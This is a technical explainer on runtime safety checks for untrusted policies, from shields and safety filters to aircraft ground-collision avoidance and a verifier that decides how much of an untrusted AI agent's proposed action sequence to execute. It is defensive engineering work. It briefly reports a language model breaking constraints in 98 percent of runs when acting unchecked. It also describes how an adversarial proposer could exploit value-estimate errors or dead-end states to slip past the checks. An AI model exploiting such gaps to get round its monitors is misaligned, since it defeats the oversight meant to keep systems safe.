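# Runtime verification of action sequences compared with shields, control barrier functions, deferral and move-blocking predictive control

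## What does a runtime safety check have to establish?

Runtime verification of action sequences lets a machine or program run under a policy that nobody has proved safe. The policy, which may be a learned controller or a language model, proposes several actions at once. A separate, much simpler component checks the sequence and decides how many of the actions to execute. Related techniques include safety shields and control barrier functions, which check one action at a time against a region of safe states, and filters that simulate an emergency manoeuvre before allowing an action. Selective prediction and deferral hand doubtful cases to an expert, and move-blocking predictive control plans ahead while holding its actions constant over several steps to save computation. All of these methods have to deal with actions that look harmless now but make a later accident unavoidable.

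At each step of a control loop, the system is in some state, a set of numbers sufficient to predict its behaviour. An untrusted policy, the *proposal source*, suggests an action. Executing an action causes a *transition* to the next state. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, models the next state as a function of the current state, the action and a disturbance, which covers wind, wear and modelling error. The *trusted component* sits between proposal and execution, and the safety guarantee depends on its correctness. When it refuses a proposal, a *fallback* (a trusted policy or solver) supplies an action instead.

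Engineers add a trusted runtime check because the alternative is to verify the policy itself. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) note that commercial aviation has to address any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours, and that neural network controllers are often too complex for rigorous guarantees. With a runtime check, engineers need to prove only that the check and the fallback are correct, and the proof stays valid if the source of the proposed actions later changes. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues caution that this arrangement is meant to raise confidence in a controller that already deserves some, not to justify using an untrustworthy one.

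### Observing a run and changing it

Runtime verification, in the narrow sense, means observing a run and judging whether it meets a specification, as a cockpit warning system does when it calls "pull up". Runtime enforcement means changing the run so that it meets the specification, for example by taking over the controls.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that a monitor can enforce at most safety properties if it observes only the steps a program has taken and the one it is about to take, and can intervene only by halting the program. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and any violation occurs after finitely many steps and cannot be undone by later ones. "Send no message after reading a file" is a safety property, but "every customer who pays is eventually served" is not, because any unfinished run could still satisfy it, so the monitor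 never has grounds to halt the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* later proved that monitors able to insert and suppress actions can enforce some properties that are not safety properties.

Such a monitor also cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's counterexample is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The monitor cannot enforce this rule because time keeps passing after it halts the program. It could enforce the rule if the limit were counted in execution steps. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues gave an exact condition for enforceability by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, a monitor can enforce a ban on logins for three time units after a failure by blocking them. It cannot enforce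 a rule that every request receive a delivery within three time units, because it can neither cause the delivery nor stop time.

Like the clock, a moving vehicle keeps going when a monitor refuses a command. "Never hit the wall" is a safety property, but the monitor cannot enforce it by refusal alone, because momentum may carry the vehicle into the wall. A check on a physical system therefore has to look ahead, which requires a model of the transitions, and Schneider's monitors by definition do not have one.

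### A cart and a wall

Take a cart that rolls towards a wall. The gap is d metres and the speed towards the wall is v metres per second. Once a second a controller chooses an acceleration a between −1 and 1, and the cart holds it for the whole second:

next gap = d − v − a/2

next speed = v + a

The cart fails if the gap d becomes negative. Full braking is a = −1. From speed 3, the cart then travels 2.5 m in the first second, 1.5 m in the next and 0.5 m in the last, for a total of 4.5 m. For any whole-number speed v, the total is v²/2, so a state is safe when d is at least v²/2. A cart moving away from the wall needs only a gap that is not negative. The formula can underestimate the stopping distance at fractional speeds. For example, a cart at speed 0.5 that must come to rest after exactly one second, without reversing, travels 0.25 m, while the formula gives 0.125 m. Hobbs and colleagues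 reach the same rule for this system in continuous time, using the example of a car approaching a wall.

The standing proposal throughout is to coast for four seconds, starting from a gap of 10 m at speed 3.

| Seconds coasted | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Failure? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 4.5 | no | yes |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 4.5 | no | yes |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 | no | no |
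| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4.5 | no | no |
| 4 | −2 | 3 | – | yes | no |

After two seconds the cart is still 4 m from the wall, but a collision is already unavoidable. Even with full braking, the gap over the next three steps would be 1.5, 0 and −0.5 m, so the cart would reach the wall at 1 m/s. A monitor that tested only whether the next state is a failure would approve three coasting actions and reject the fourth, when the cart is 1 m from the wall and it is too late to prevent the collision.

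The *constraint set* contains every state that is not itself a failure; for the cart, these are the states with d ≥ 0. A *safe set* is a subset of the constraint set in which some policy can keep the system forever. This property is called *controlled invariance*: from each state in the set, the policy has an action whose next state is also in the set. A check on one transition can therefore replace a check on an infinite future. For the cart, the set d ≥ v²/2 has this property. If the cart brakes fully from a state in this set, the next gap is at least v²/2 − v + 1/2 = (v − 1)²/2, which is the minimum gap for the new speed, v − 1. At speed 0 the cart stays where it is.

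Small safe sets are easy to find. For example, the set of all collision-free states at rest is safe, but a robot confined to it can never move. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to find a safe merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. The largest safe set, which they call the maximal safe set and others call the viability kernel, restricts the proposal source least. One method treats computing this set as a game against the disturbance, but nobody can compute it for most systems of practical interest, so working filters use smaller ones.

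The states a filter can treat as safe also depend on its fallback. A *recoverable state* is one from which the available fallback can avoid every failure, not just one from which an ideal policy could. If the cart's fallback brakes at half strength, the cart needs 9 m to stop from speed 3. The state with a gap of 7 m is then still in the maximal safe set but no longer recoverable.

### Monitor, intervention, fallback

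A *safety filter* is any runtime mechanism that monitors proposed actions and changes those that would endanger safety. Hsu and colleagues show that very different filters have the same parts. A monitor checks the proposed action, and if it is unacceptable, an intervention scheme either switches to the fallback or searches for an acceptable action close to the proposed one. Both parts rely on the fallback, sometimes only implicitly.

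A monitor may pass an action only if the current state is not a failure and every next state that the modeled disturbances could produce is recoverable. It may also reject actions that meet both conditions. If the system starts in a state where the fallback itself passes the check, the safety filter theorem guarantees safety for all time, whatever the proposal source does.

Suppose a filter executes the proposed action if the monitor passes it and the fallback action otherwise. The system starts in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the fallback can keep it safe forever. The monitor passes a proposal only if the next state is also recoverable. If it rejects the proposal, the fallback acts, and the next state is recoverable because the fallback can continue to keep the system safe from there. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The filter only has to keep the fallback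 available, and may never need to run it.

Hsu and colleagues state the theorem more generally, for any filter whose executed action passes the monitor whenever the fallback would pass. Read strictly, this condition puts no limit on what the filter executes if an overly conservative monitor rejects even the fallback in a recoverable state. A filter that defaults to the fallback avoids this problem.

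Safety and performance can be designed separately without losing performance if the safety filter is perfect. Such a filter overrides only actions that would immediately take the system out of the maximal safe set, and the best policy running behind it performs as well as the best policy that respects safety on its own. A filter with a smaller safe set or a weaker fallback also blocks safe actions, which reduces task performance.

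### How strong a guarantee

The theorem gives a worst-case guarantee, which holds for every disturbance within stated bounds. A probabilistic guarantee allows failure with a small probability δ. An average guarantee limits only an expected value, such as the mean penalty over many runs.

The cart example shows how much worst-case, probabilistic and average guarantees can differ. Suppose that ice covers the rails on one day in a hundred and halves the braking, and that the cart makes one stop a day. Stopping from speed 3 takes 4.5 m on dry rails and 9 m on ice. A worst-case guarantee therefore needs a gap of 9 m at that speed, but a designer who accepts a failure probability of δ = 0.01 for a single stop needs only 4.5 m. The average margin can be positive even if the cart crashes on icy days. From a gap of 5 m, a dry stop leaves 0.5 m to spare and an icy one falls 4 m short, so the mean margin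 is 0.455 m. A probabilistic guarantee may cover one step, a fixed horizon or the whole run, and the risk depends on which. If the weather is independent from day to day, a 1 percent risk per stop becomes a risk of about 63 percent over a hundred stops.

Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees appropriate for a robot vacuum cleaner but are wary of them for cars, where the dangerous events are the rare ones that a statistical assessment tends to miss. Worst-case guarantees hold only within their assumed bounds. *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that overrides a human operator's joystick whenever it cannot confirm that the backup controller could still keep the craft's pointing angle within its limit. The check takes about a millisecond in a loop that updates ten times a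 second, and it covers every disturbance torque within a given range but guarantees nothing outside it. Hsu and colleagues argue that a safety guarantee only names the conditions under which a system will avoid a specified class of failures, in reply to the objection critics sometimes raise that such guarantees aim at absolute safety and so set an impossible standard.

### Ground-collision avoidance in aircraft

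In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, and the unconscious pilot could not respond to the cockpit warning or to the instructor shouting over the radio. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues, who recount the incident, present the system as a safety filter for actions proposed by a human.

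The US Air Force Research Laboratory and Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. The software uses GPS and a digital terrain database to check whether the projected path of a recovery manoeuvre, with a buffer, would meet the ground. If it would, the software starts the manoeuvre. On the F-16, the manoeuvre is always the same roll and 5g pull, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots recognise from their training.

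The requirements for the collision avoidance system, in order of precedence, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. This order proved critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot thought that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off, leaving them unprotected. The designers therefore needed to know how late the system had to intervene to avoid being a nuisance. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and began recovering when they no longer felt comfortable continuing. The results led to the criterion that an intervention is nuisance-free if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the point at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. By the same measure, the cart has 1.83 seconds left at 10 m and 0.83 seconds left at 7 m. Because its controller decides only once a second, the cart has to brake immediately at 7 m.

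Auto GCAS's guarantee has conditions, some of them deliberate. The system must stay inactive during landings and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Pilots can also choose smaller buffers for low flying, or turn it off. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 percent of F-16 fatalities to flying a controllable aircraft into terrain and estimates that 98 percent of these are preventable. This is an estimate about real flying rather than a theorem about a model. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. The US Navy's 2026 budget request stated that the system "could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 mishaps", according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). The Navy is now about to install it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according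 to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026).

### Three questions for every method

We can compare the methods by what the trusted component checks (a state, an action, a simulated escape or a whole sequence), when it intervenes, and what it guarantees under which assumptions. These properties constrain one another. On dry rails, a filter that can apply full brakes can let the cart coast for the first second from 10 m, because the cart will still have 7 m left and needs only 4.5 m to stop. If the guarantee must also cover ice, stopping may take 9 m, so the filter must reject that first action.

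## How does a trusted verifier decide how much of a proposed sequence to execute?

Some fallbacks are too slow to call for every action. A power-grid scheduler may rely on a trusted optimisation solver that plans many hours ahead, but the controller executes only the first action of each plan before calling the solver again. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, propose a way to skip most of these calls. In their method, Certificate-Gated Prefix Acceptance, an untrusted policy proposes a sequence of actions, and the controller executes the longest opening stretch, or *prefix*, that passes two fast checks. On one power-scheduling problem, the checks took less than five milliseconds per decision, compared with more than eleven seconds for the solver.

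One round of the algorithm runs as follows:

1. The proposal source suggests K actions from the current state.
2. The verifier simulates the actions in order, adding up their cost, and stops at the first transition that breaks a constraint. It discards that action and all later ones.
3. For every prefix that remains, a value test compares the cost of executing it with the cost of using the fallback instead. The controller *commits* to the longest prefix that passes, which means that it executes all of those actions without a new decision in between.
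4. If no prefix passes, the fallback solver supplies a single action, which the verifier checks before the controller executes it.

The next round starts from the new state. Handing a decision to the solver in step 4 is a *deferral*, which other researchers have studied as a skill that models can learn. The trusted component consists of the verifier, the value estimate and the fallback. The proposal source can be a simple rule, a neural network, a language model or an adversary.

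### The analogy with speculative decoding

The algorithm's structure comes from speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up language models. A large model normally produces one token (a word or part of a word) per run. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) describes a scheme in which a small draft model writes several tokens and the large target model then computes its own probabilities for all the positions in parallel. Suppose the draft model gave a token probability q and the target model gives it probability p. Speculative decoding keeps the token if q is at most p, and otherwise keeps it with probability p/q. A token with q = 0.5 and p = 0.3 therefore has a 60 percent chance of being kept. At the first rejection, speculative decoding drops the rest of the draft and samples a replacement token with probability proportional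 to max(0, p − q).

This correction gives the output exactly the distribution that the target model would produce alone, so a poor draft model only slows generation. If each draft token has an independent chance α of acceptance, one round with γ draft tokens yields (1 − α^(γ+1))/(1 − α) tokens on average, or 3.69 tokens for α = 0.8 and γ = 5. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues published a similar scheme at about the same time in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023) and measured a speed-up of 2 to 2.5 times on a 70-billion-parameter model.

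In speculative decoding, the large model checks each proposal, so it runs in every round. In prefix acceptance, a fast simulation and a cost estimate do the checking, and the solver runs only when nothing passes. This saves more solver time, but the executed actions may differ from those the solver would have produced. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) keeps the stricter rule for software agents, committing predicted actions only if they match the agent's actual actions. Zhou and colleagues accept actions that do not match, as long as the extra cost stays within a budget.

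A language model can also delete a rejected token before anyone reads it, whereas rejection in a physical system can't undo actions already executed, such as a cart coasting for three seconds.

### The value test

Let V(s) be the total cost of running the fallback from state s to the end of the task, and let V̂(s) be a fast estimate of it, which may come from a table, a forecast or a neural network. Let g be the cost of the prefix. The prefix passes if

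g + V̂(end) ≤ V̂(start) + τ|V̂(start)|

The left side is the estimated cost of executing the prefix and then switching to the fallback. The right side is the estimated cost of using the fallback from the start, plus a fractional tolerance τ. With V̂(start) = 100 and τ = 0.04, the limit is 104. A three-step prefix that costs 30 and ends in a state with V̂ = 73 totals 103 and passes. Adding a fourth step raises the prefix cost to 42 and ends in a state with V̂ = 64, for a total of 106, which fails, so the controller executes three actions.

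Choosing the longest passing prefix saves the most solver calls but does not minimise cost. If the first two actions alone cost 20 and ended in a state with a value of 80, they would match the fallback exactly, but the controller would still choose the three-step prefix, which has an estimated excess of 3. The rule can also accept three steps when the first step alone would fail, because a high-cost first action may reduce later costs enough to offset its own.

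Because the tolerance is a percentage of the remaining cost, it depends on costs that no decision can affect. Suppose the task has ten steps left and each step gains an unavoidable cost of 10. V̂(start) rises from 100 to 200, and the limit rises to 208. The four-step prefix now costs 82 and leaves an estimated 124, for a total of 206, so it passes. The choice itself has not changed, so anyone who sets τ should first subtract unavoidable costs.

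Control engineers had already used cost conditions to decide how long a controller could wait before planning again. Hashimoto, Adachi and Dimarogonas (2016), in *Self-triggered Model Predictive Control for Continuous-Time Systems*, solve several planning problems in parallel, each holding the first control value for a different length of time, and choose the longest interval that still guarantees the required performance. They do this to send fewer messages over a network. Their trusted controller generates all the candidates itself, so it solves more optimisation problems at each decision, whereas Zhou and colleagues take the candidates from an untrusted source to solve fewer.

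### How the costs add up over a run

*Regret* is the extra cost of a run compared with using the fallback solver at every step. The value test limits it through a short calculation. Assume first that the estimate is exact, so that V̂ = V. Call the stretch of actions in one accepted prefix a segment. A segment that starts in state sᵢ and ends in state sᵢ₊₁ has passed the test, so its cost satisfies

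gᵢ ≤ V(sᵢ) − V(sᵢ₊₁) + τ|V(sᵢ)|

If the fallback plans for the same remaining time as in the reference run, the cost of a fallback action is exactly V(before) − V(after), because V(before) is defined as the cost of that action plus that of continuing with the fallback. Otherwise, Zhou and colleagues add a non-negative slack ρ for that action.

Now add up these costs over the whole run. The end of each segment is the start of the next, so every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel. What remains is V at the start of the run minus V at the end. The end value is zero, since there is nothing left to pay, and the start value is the cost of using the fallback throughout. Therefore

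regret ≤ sum of τ|V(sᵢ)| over accepted segments + sum of ρ over fallback actions

In practice the controller has only the estimate V̂. Suppose V̂ is wrong by at most ε at each end of every accepted segment. The value test uses V̂ for the start value, the end value and the tolerance, which introduces errors of at most ε, ε and τε. Each accepted segment therefore adds at most (2 + τ)ε to the bound. With ε = 1 in the example above, this addition is 2.04. A prefix that only just passes at 104 could have a true start value of 99 and a true end value one higher than estimated. Its true excess would then be 6, which equals the bound of 0.04 × 99 + 2.04.

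The error term for a segment is the same whether it contains one action or ten, because the calculation doesn't use estimates at the intermediate states. Splitting a run into fewer, longer segments therefore gives a better guarantee. For example, suppose the remaining cost of a 24-step run falls evenly from 100 to zero, and τ = 0.04. The tolerances sum to 14 for six accepted segments of four steps each, and to 50 for 24 segments of one step. With ε = 1, the error terms add about 12 in the first case and 49 in the second. A tolerance of 4 percent per segment therefore does not limit the regret of a run to 4 percent.

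This is an upper bound, and actual regret may be much lower. Regret is measured against the fallback, which need not be optimal, so it can be negative, and a run that matches a poor fallback has no regret. *Act on the Low Frequencies* (2026) uses a different comparison for robots that receive their actions in chunks. Its certificate bounds the regret, at a single state, of executing a given prefix relative to every other option the controller could have waited for.

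### Calibrating the estimate

So far ε is an assumption. Zhou and colleagues measure it with conformal calibration, a statistical method that turns past prediction errors into an error band. Their neural network predicts five quantiles of the remaining cost. The median is the estimate, and the gap between the 10 percent and 90 percent quantiles indicates how uncertain the network is at that state. On held-out runs of the fallback, they compare the median with the cost the fallback actually incurred and divide the error by the gap. They then choose a multiplier α large enough that a target share of these scaled errors fall at or below it. The error band at a new state is ε(s) = α × gap.

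The calibrated test uses the unfavourable edge of the band at both ends:

g + V̂(end) + ε(end) ≤ V̂(start) − ε(start) + τ|V̂(start)|

With bands of 1 at both ends, the three-step prefix from the example fails, because 30 + 73 + 1 = 104 and the limit is now 103. A two-step prefix with a cost of 20 and an estimated end value of 81 passes, because 20 + 81 + 1 = 102. If the true values lie inside their bands, the two margins cover the estimation errors, and the true excess of an accepted segment is at most τ|V̂(start)|. The published bound still includes the full (2 + τ)ε term, so it is looser than necessary for this test.

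For the regret bound to hold over a whole run with probability 1 − δ, all the bands in the run must be correct at once. A run of T steps has at most T + 1 states at which a segment starts or ends, so Zhou and colleagues' theorem allows each band a failure probability of δ/(T + 1). For a run of 24 steps and δ = 0.1, that is 0.4 percent per state. They report bands with target coverage of 80 and 90 percent. Even at 90 percent coverage, the failure probabilities over 25 states add up to 250 percent, which is above 100 percent and so gives no guarantee for the whole run. The tests with these bands provide evidence about average cost, but they do not implement the theorem's high-probability guarantee.

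The theorem also requires the calibration states to be *exchangeable* with the states met in operation, meaning that shuffling the two groups together must leave their joint distribution unchanged. This is hard to guarantee when proposals can come from any source. The calibration states come from runs of the fallback, but in operation accepted prefixes can lead to states that the fallback rarely visits. An adversary could look for states where the network underestimates the remaining cost. Even without an adversary, the problem exists to some extent, because a prefix is more likely to pass if V̂ is too low at its end.

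The bound with a fixed ε does not need exchangeability. An engineer can compute the fallback's true cost from each segment's end points and check how large the errors were, but only after the run, so the check gives no warning beforehand.

### Why the source and the estimate cannot affect safety

Every executed transition satisfies the constraints because the controller executes an action only if the verifier has accepted its transition. If the verifier accepts none of the proposed actions, the fallback supplies one that the verifier does accept. This guarantee holds however the source chooses its proposals, so a malicious source can only waste time or raise costs within the budget. One language model broke constraints in 98 percent of runs when it acted directly, but caused no violations when the verifier checked its proposals.

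The argument does not depend on V̂ either, because the value test only chooses among prefixes that the verifier has already accepted. A badly wrong estimate may select a prefix that performs poorly or reject one that performs well, but it cannot make the controller execute a transition that the verifier refused.

This separation would disappear if the feasibility check were a learned approximation. Suppose a network estimates the cart's next gap with an error of up to 0.3 m and accepts any action whose estimated gap is not negative. It could estimate a true gap of −0.2 m as 0.1 m and accept an action that causes a collision. Zhou and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that the feasibility check must be exact, but their counterexample rules out only approximations without a safety margin. A check that required an estimated gap of at least 0.3 m would never accept a collision if the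 error never exceeded 0.3 m.

Such a bound is usually unavailable for a neural network. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation on learned safety functions, points out that a small error near the boundary can make an unsafe state look safe, and that good accuracy on sampled states does not guarantee accuracy between them. Conformal calibration does not solve this problem, because it allows a certain share of errors. Occasional errors in V̂ cost money, but in the feasibility check they can cause a crash.

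### When the fallback has no safe action left

The whole safety argument depends on the assumption that at every reachable state, the fallback has an action that the verifier accepts. Without this assumption, step 4 of the algorithm may have no action to execute.

In the cart example, a verifier that checks only whether each transition keeps the gap nonnegative accepts the first three of the four proposed coasting actions. If the value test also accepts them, the cart coasts to d = 1 and v = 3. Even full braking then gives a next gap of −1.5 m, so the fallback has no admissible action and the cart crashes.

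The verifier's simulation reached the collision, but the algorithm discarded only the action during which it occurred and kept the earlier ones that had made it unavoidable. Shortening the proposals would not help, because the problem is the condition that the verifier checks. With K = 1, the same verifier would approve the three coasting actions in separate rounds, and the cart would end up in the same place.

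The value test cannot be relied on to reject a prefix that ends in a state from which a crash is certain. An exact V would reject it if the cost of such a state were infinite, but a learned V̂ may give the state a moderate cost. Relying on the test would therefore make safety depend on V̂, even though safety was supposed to be independent of it. The assumption that V̂ is within ε of V also fails if V is infinite.

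Safety is thus independent of the source only if the assumption covers every state that *any* sequence of accepted transitions can reach. Showing that the fallback has always found an action in its own runs is not enough, because it would have braked before reaching d = 1 and v = 3. Zhou and colleagues say their algorithm maintains "viability", by which they mean only that every executed transition belongs to the set the verifier accepts. In control theory, a state is viable if some policy can avoid failure forever from that state. The two meanings coincide only if the verifier's set was built so that every accepted transition leads to a viable state.

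Systems that verify whole sequences can run out of verified options. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes driving software that brakes if it cannot find an acceptable trajectory, and notes that braking does not carry the same assurance as a verified trajectory. The controller in *Test-Time Constraint-Aware Diffusion Predictive Control* (2026) first generates more candidates, then continues with the unused part of the previous plan. If that runs out too, it takes the first action of whichever sequence violates the constraints least. Continuing a verified plan is reasonable while the constraints stay the same and the system follows the plan accurately, but the plan eventually ends, and the controller is not guaranteed to find another by then.

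### Where the assumption holds

The simplest case is a system that can always do nothing. A battery constrained only by a minimum and maximum charge can sit idle in any permitted state without its charge changing. The verifier then only needs to check transitions, because every state that satisfies the constraints has an admissible action. The same is true of a vehicle slow enough to stop within one control step, if the verifier also checks that there is room to stop.

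Additional constraints can remove this property. Zhou and colleagues' battery problem, for example, also limits the grid connection. Suppose a house needs 6 kW for an hour but may import at most 5 kW, so the battery has to supply the remaining 1 kWh. A prefix that empties the battery an hour earlier may satisfy every constraint while it runs and still leave the fallback without an admissible action. The assumption holds if the import limit is always higher than the demand, or if the verifier keeps enough energy in reserve.

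Their other main test problem is unit commitment, which means deciding which power stations run and when. A station that shuts down has to stay off for a minimum time. Suppose two stations can each produce 100 MW, and demand is 90 MW now but will peak at 150 MW in three hours. If one station shuts down now and cannot restart for six hours, all the transitions before the peak are feasible, but only 100 MW is available at the peak. A verifier that simulates as far as the peak and cuts the sequence at the first infeasible transition will still approve the shutdown, just as it approved the cart's first three seconds of coasting.

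The experiments recorded no violations on either problem. This suggests that the fallback found an admissible action whenever one was needed, but it does not prove that every reachable state had one.

### Checking recoverability

When doing nothing is not always safe, the verifier has to check more than the next state's constraints. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) requires every accepted state-action pair to lead to a state that has at least one accepted action, so the verifier can never lead the system into a dead end. The largest set of pairs that meets this condition contains exactly those whose action keeps a viable state viable. Any pair outside it leads to failure in finite time.

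Prefix acceptance also requires that the fallback be able to find the accepted action. The verifier should therefore accept only transitions to recoverable states. If the run starts in a recoverable state, the requirement then follows from the check and need not be assumed, by the same step-by-step argument used for a single-action filter.

With full braking as the fallback, the cart's verifier has to test d ≥ v²/2. If the source goes on proposing four seconds of coasting in every round and every prefix passes the value test, the run looks like this:

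| Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Coasting steps accepted | What the cart does | Next gap (m) | Next speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1 | coasts | 7 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | brakes | 4.5 | 2 |
| 4.5 | 2 | 1 | coasts | 2.5 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 0 | brakes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | brakes | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | stays at rest | 0.5 | 0 |

The cart stops half a metre from the wall, although the source never proposed braking. Keeping the cart safe made it slower, because the fallback had to act in three of the first five rounds.

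Making a verifier stricter does not necessarily make it safer. Suppose that, for passenger comfort, the cart's verifier also rejects any braking harder than half strength but still tests d ≥ v²/2. At d = 4.5 and v = 3, only full braking keeps the cart within the test, and the new rule forbids it. The verifier now rejects every action, even though it accepted the transition that brought the cart there. An engineer who adds such a rule has to recompute the set of recoverable states for half-strength braking. In the terms of *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, a subset of a valid set of pairs need not be valid.

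*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses a search algorithm that maintains a growing *losing set* of states to avoid. The algorithm keeps an action only if the action passes a one-step safety check and every state it could lead to has a safe continuation. This rejects actions that are harmless at first but lead to a later violation.

The cart's set of recoverable states has a simple formula, but most systems' sets do not. According to the dissertation on robot navigation, the standard grid method for computing the largest safe set is typically practical only up to five or six state variables. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) uses a much smaller set, the states in which a quadrotor drone has landed. A verifier can still let the drone fly as long as the drone can land from the state at the end of the prefix,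 which the verifier can check by simulating the fallback.

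## What does a shield check before it lets an action through?

A shield checks whether a proposed action could take the system out of a safe set that engineers compute in advance from a model and a specification. For the cart, the shield applies the test d ≥ v²/2, which the prefix verifier also needed, to one action at a time. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues introduced the idea in *Shield Synthesis* (2015) for systems that react continuously to their surroundings. Alshiekh and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018).

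### Computing the safe set as a game

The cart's safe set follows from simple arithmetic, but for most systems an algorithm has to find it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as a game between the controller and the environment. The controller picks an action, and the environment then picks one of the outcomes the model allows for that action. The controller loses if the system ever reaches an unsafe state. The game has no probabilities, so an unlikely outcome counts as much as a likely one.

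A state is *dangerous* if the environment can force a loss from it, whatever the controller does. All other states form the *winning region*, which is the largest safe set of the model. To find this region, the algorithm starts with the unsafe states as the dangerous set. It then adds every state in which every available action could lead into that set, and repeats this step until there are no more states to add. The running time is proportional to the size of the model.

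Suppose the cart's acceleration can only be −1, 0 or 1, and nothing disturbs it. Full braking always leaves the largest gap and the lowest speed, so a state is dangerous if even full braking leads to a dangerous state. The table shows the gap, in metres, below which the algorithm has marked a state as dangerous.

| Pass | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
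| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 |

A fourth pass changes nothing, and the last row equals v²/2. After coasting for two seconds, the cart has d = 4 and v = 3. The third pass is the first to mark this state as dangerous, because the crash is three steps away.

Disturbances make more states dangerous. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, a delivery drone beside a building can fly north or east, but on either move the wind may push it north-east into the building. The drone's position is therefore dangerous, even though flying north would usually succeed.

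The specification can also include a deadline, such as reaching a target within 30 minutes, if the state includes a clock. Unlike Schneider's monitors, which can only halt a program, a shield can choose actions, so it can send the drone towards the target while there is still time to reach it.

### One action at a time

Because the winning region is a safe set, a shield that allows only actions certain to keep the system inside it always has an action to allow. Checking one action therefore ensures that a safe action will be available at every later step.

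The shield lets the cart coast for the first second, from 10 m to 7 m, then replaces the second coasting action with full braking, leaving the cart at d = 4.5 and v = 2. If the source keeps proposing to coast, the rest of the run is the same as with the prefix verifier that checked recoverability.

The two methods can differ when there are disturbances. Suppose a tailwind may carry the cart up to 0.5 m further in each second of motion, so that stopping from speed 3 may take up to 6 m. If the cart coasts for two seconds from a gap of 12.5 m, between 5.5 and 6.5 m will remain. A verifier that has to approve both seconds in advance must reject the second, because the remaining gap may be less than 6 m. A shield checks the second action after measuring the gap. If the first second was calm and the gap is 9.5 m, it lets the cart coast again, because at least 6 m will remain. Prefix acceptance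 can do the same only by committing to one step and then getting a new proposal.

### Offering a list or replacing an action

A *pre-shield* gives the proposal source a list of allowed actions. A *post-shield* lets the source propose any action and replaces any that is not allowed. For the cart at 10 m and speed 3, the pre-shield's list contains coasting and braking, but at 7 m it contains only braking. Both designs use the same winning region, so they give the same safety guarantee.

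With a pre-shield, the source still makes the final choice, so it can pick the allowed action that best serves its task. But the source must be able to take a list of actions as input. Some learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, but adding this ability to others can be difficult. A post-shield works with any source, but its designer has to decide which action replaces a blocked one.

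The shield in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) chooses the allowed action closest to the proposed one, though the paper notes that choosing the best replacement is still an open problem. If the source proposes to accelerate at 10 m, the closest allowed action is to coast, which forces the cart to brake fully one second later. Braking at once would let it coast in the next second. The paper uses "pre-shield" for a shield that operates during training and "post-shield" for one that operates during deployment, which differs from how Könighofer and colleagues use the terms.

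A *minimally intervening* shield, like a perfect safety filter, changes an action only when the system could otherwise leave the safe set. This minimises interference at each step, but not necessarily the number of interventions over a whole run, because the choice of replacement action affects whether later actions need changing.

### When small risks add up

If the model treats a sensor failure as possible at every moment, there may be no state from which the shield can guarantee safety, and it then has no action to allow. A *probabilistic shield* instead allows an action if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the next h steps is at most a threshold ε, assuming the controller takes the safest available actions afterwards. The horizon is finite because even a tiny risk at each step makes reaching an unsafe state almost certain in an endless run.

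In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated drone has to fly past buildings, with a 5 percent chance at each step that wind displaces it. With ε = 0, the drone learned to fly all the way around a building. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05 over 20 steps, it learned a shorter route between the buildings and earned a higher reward.

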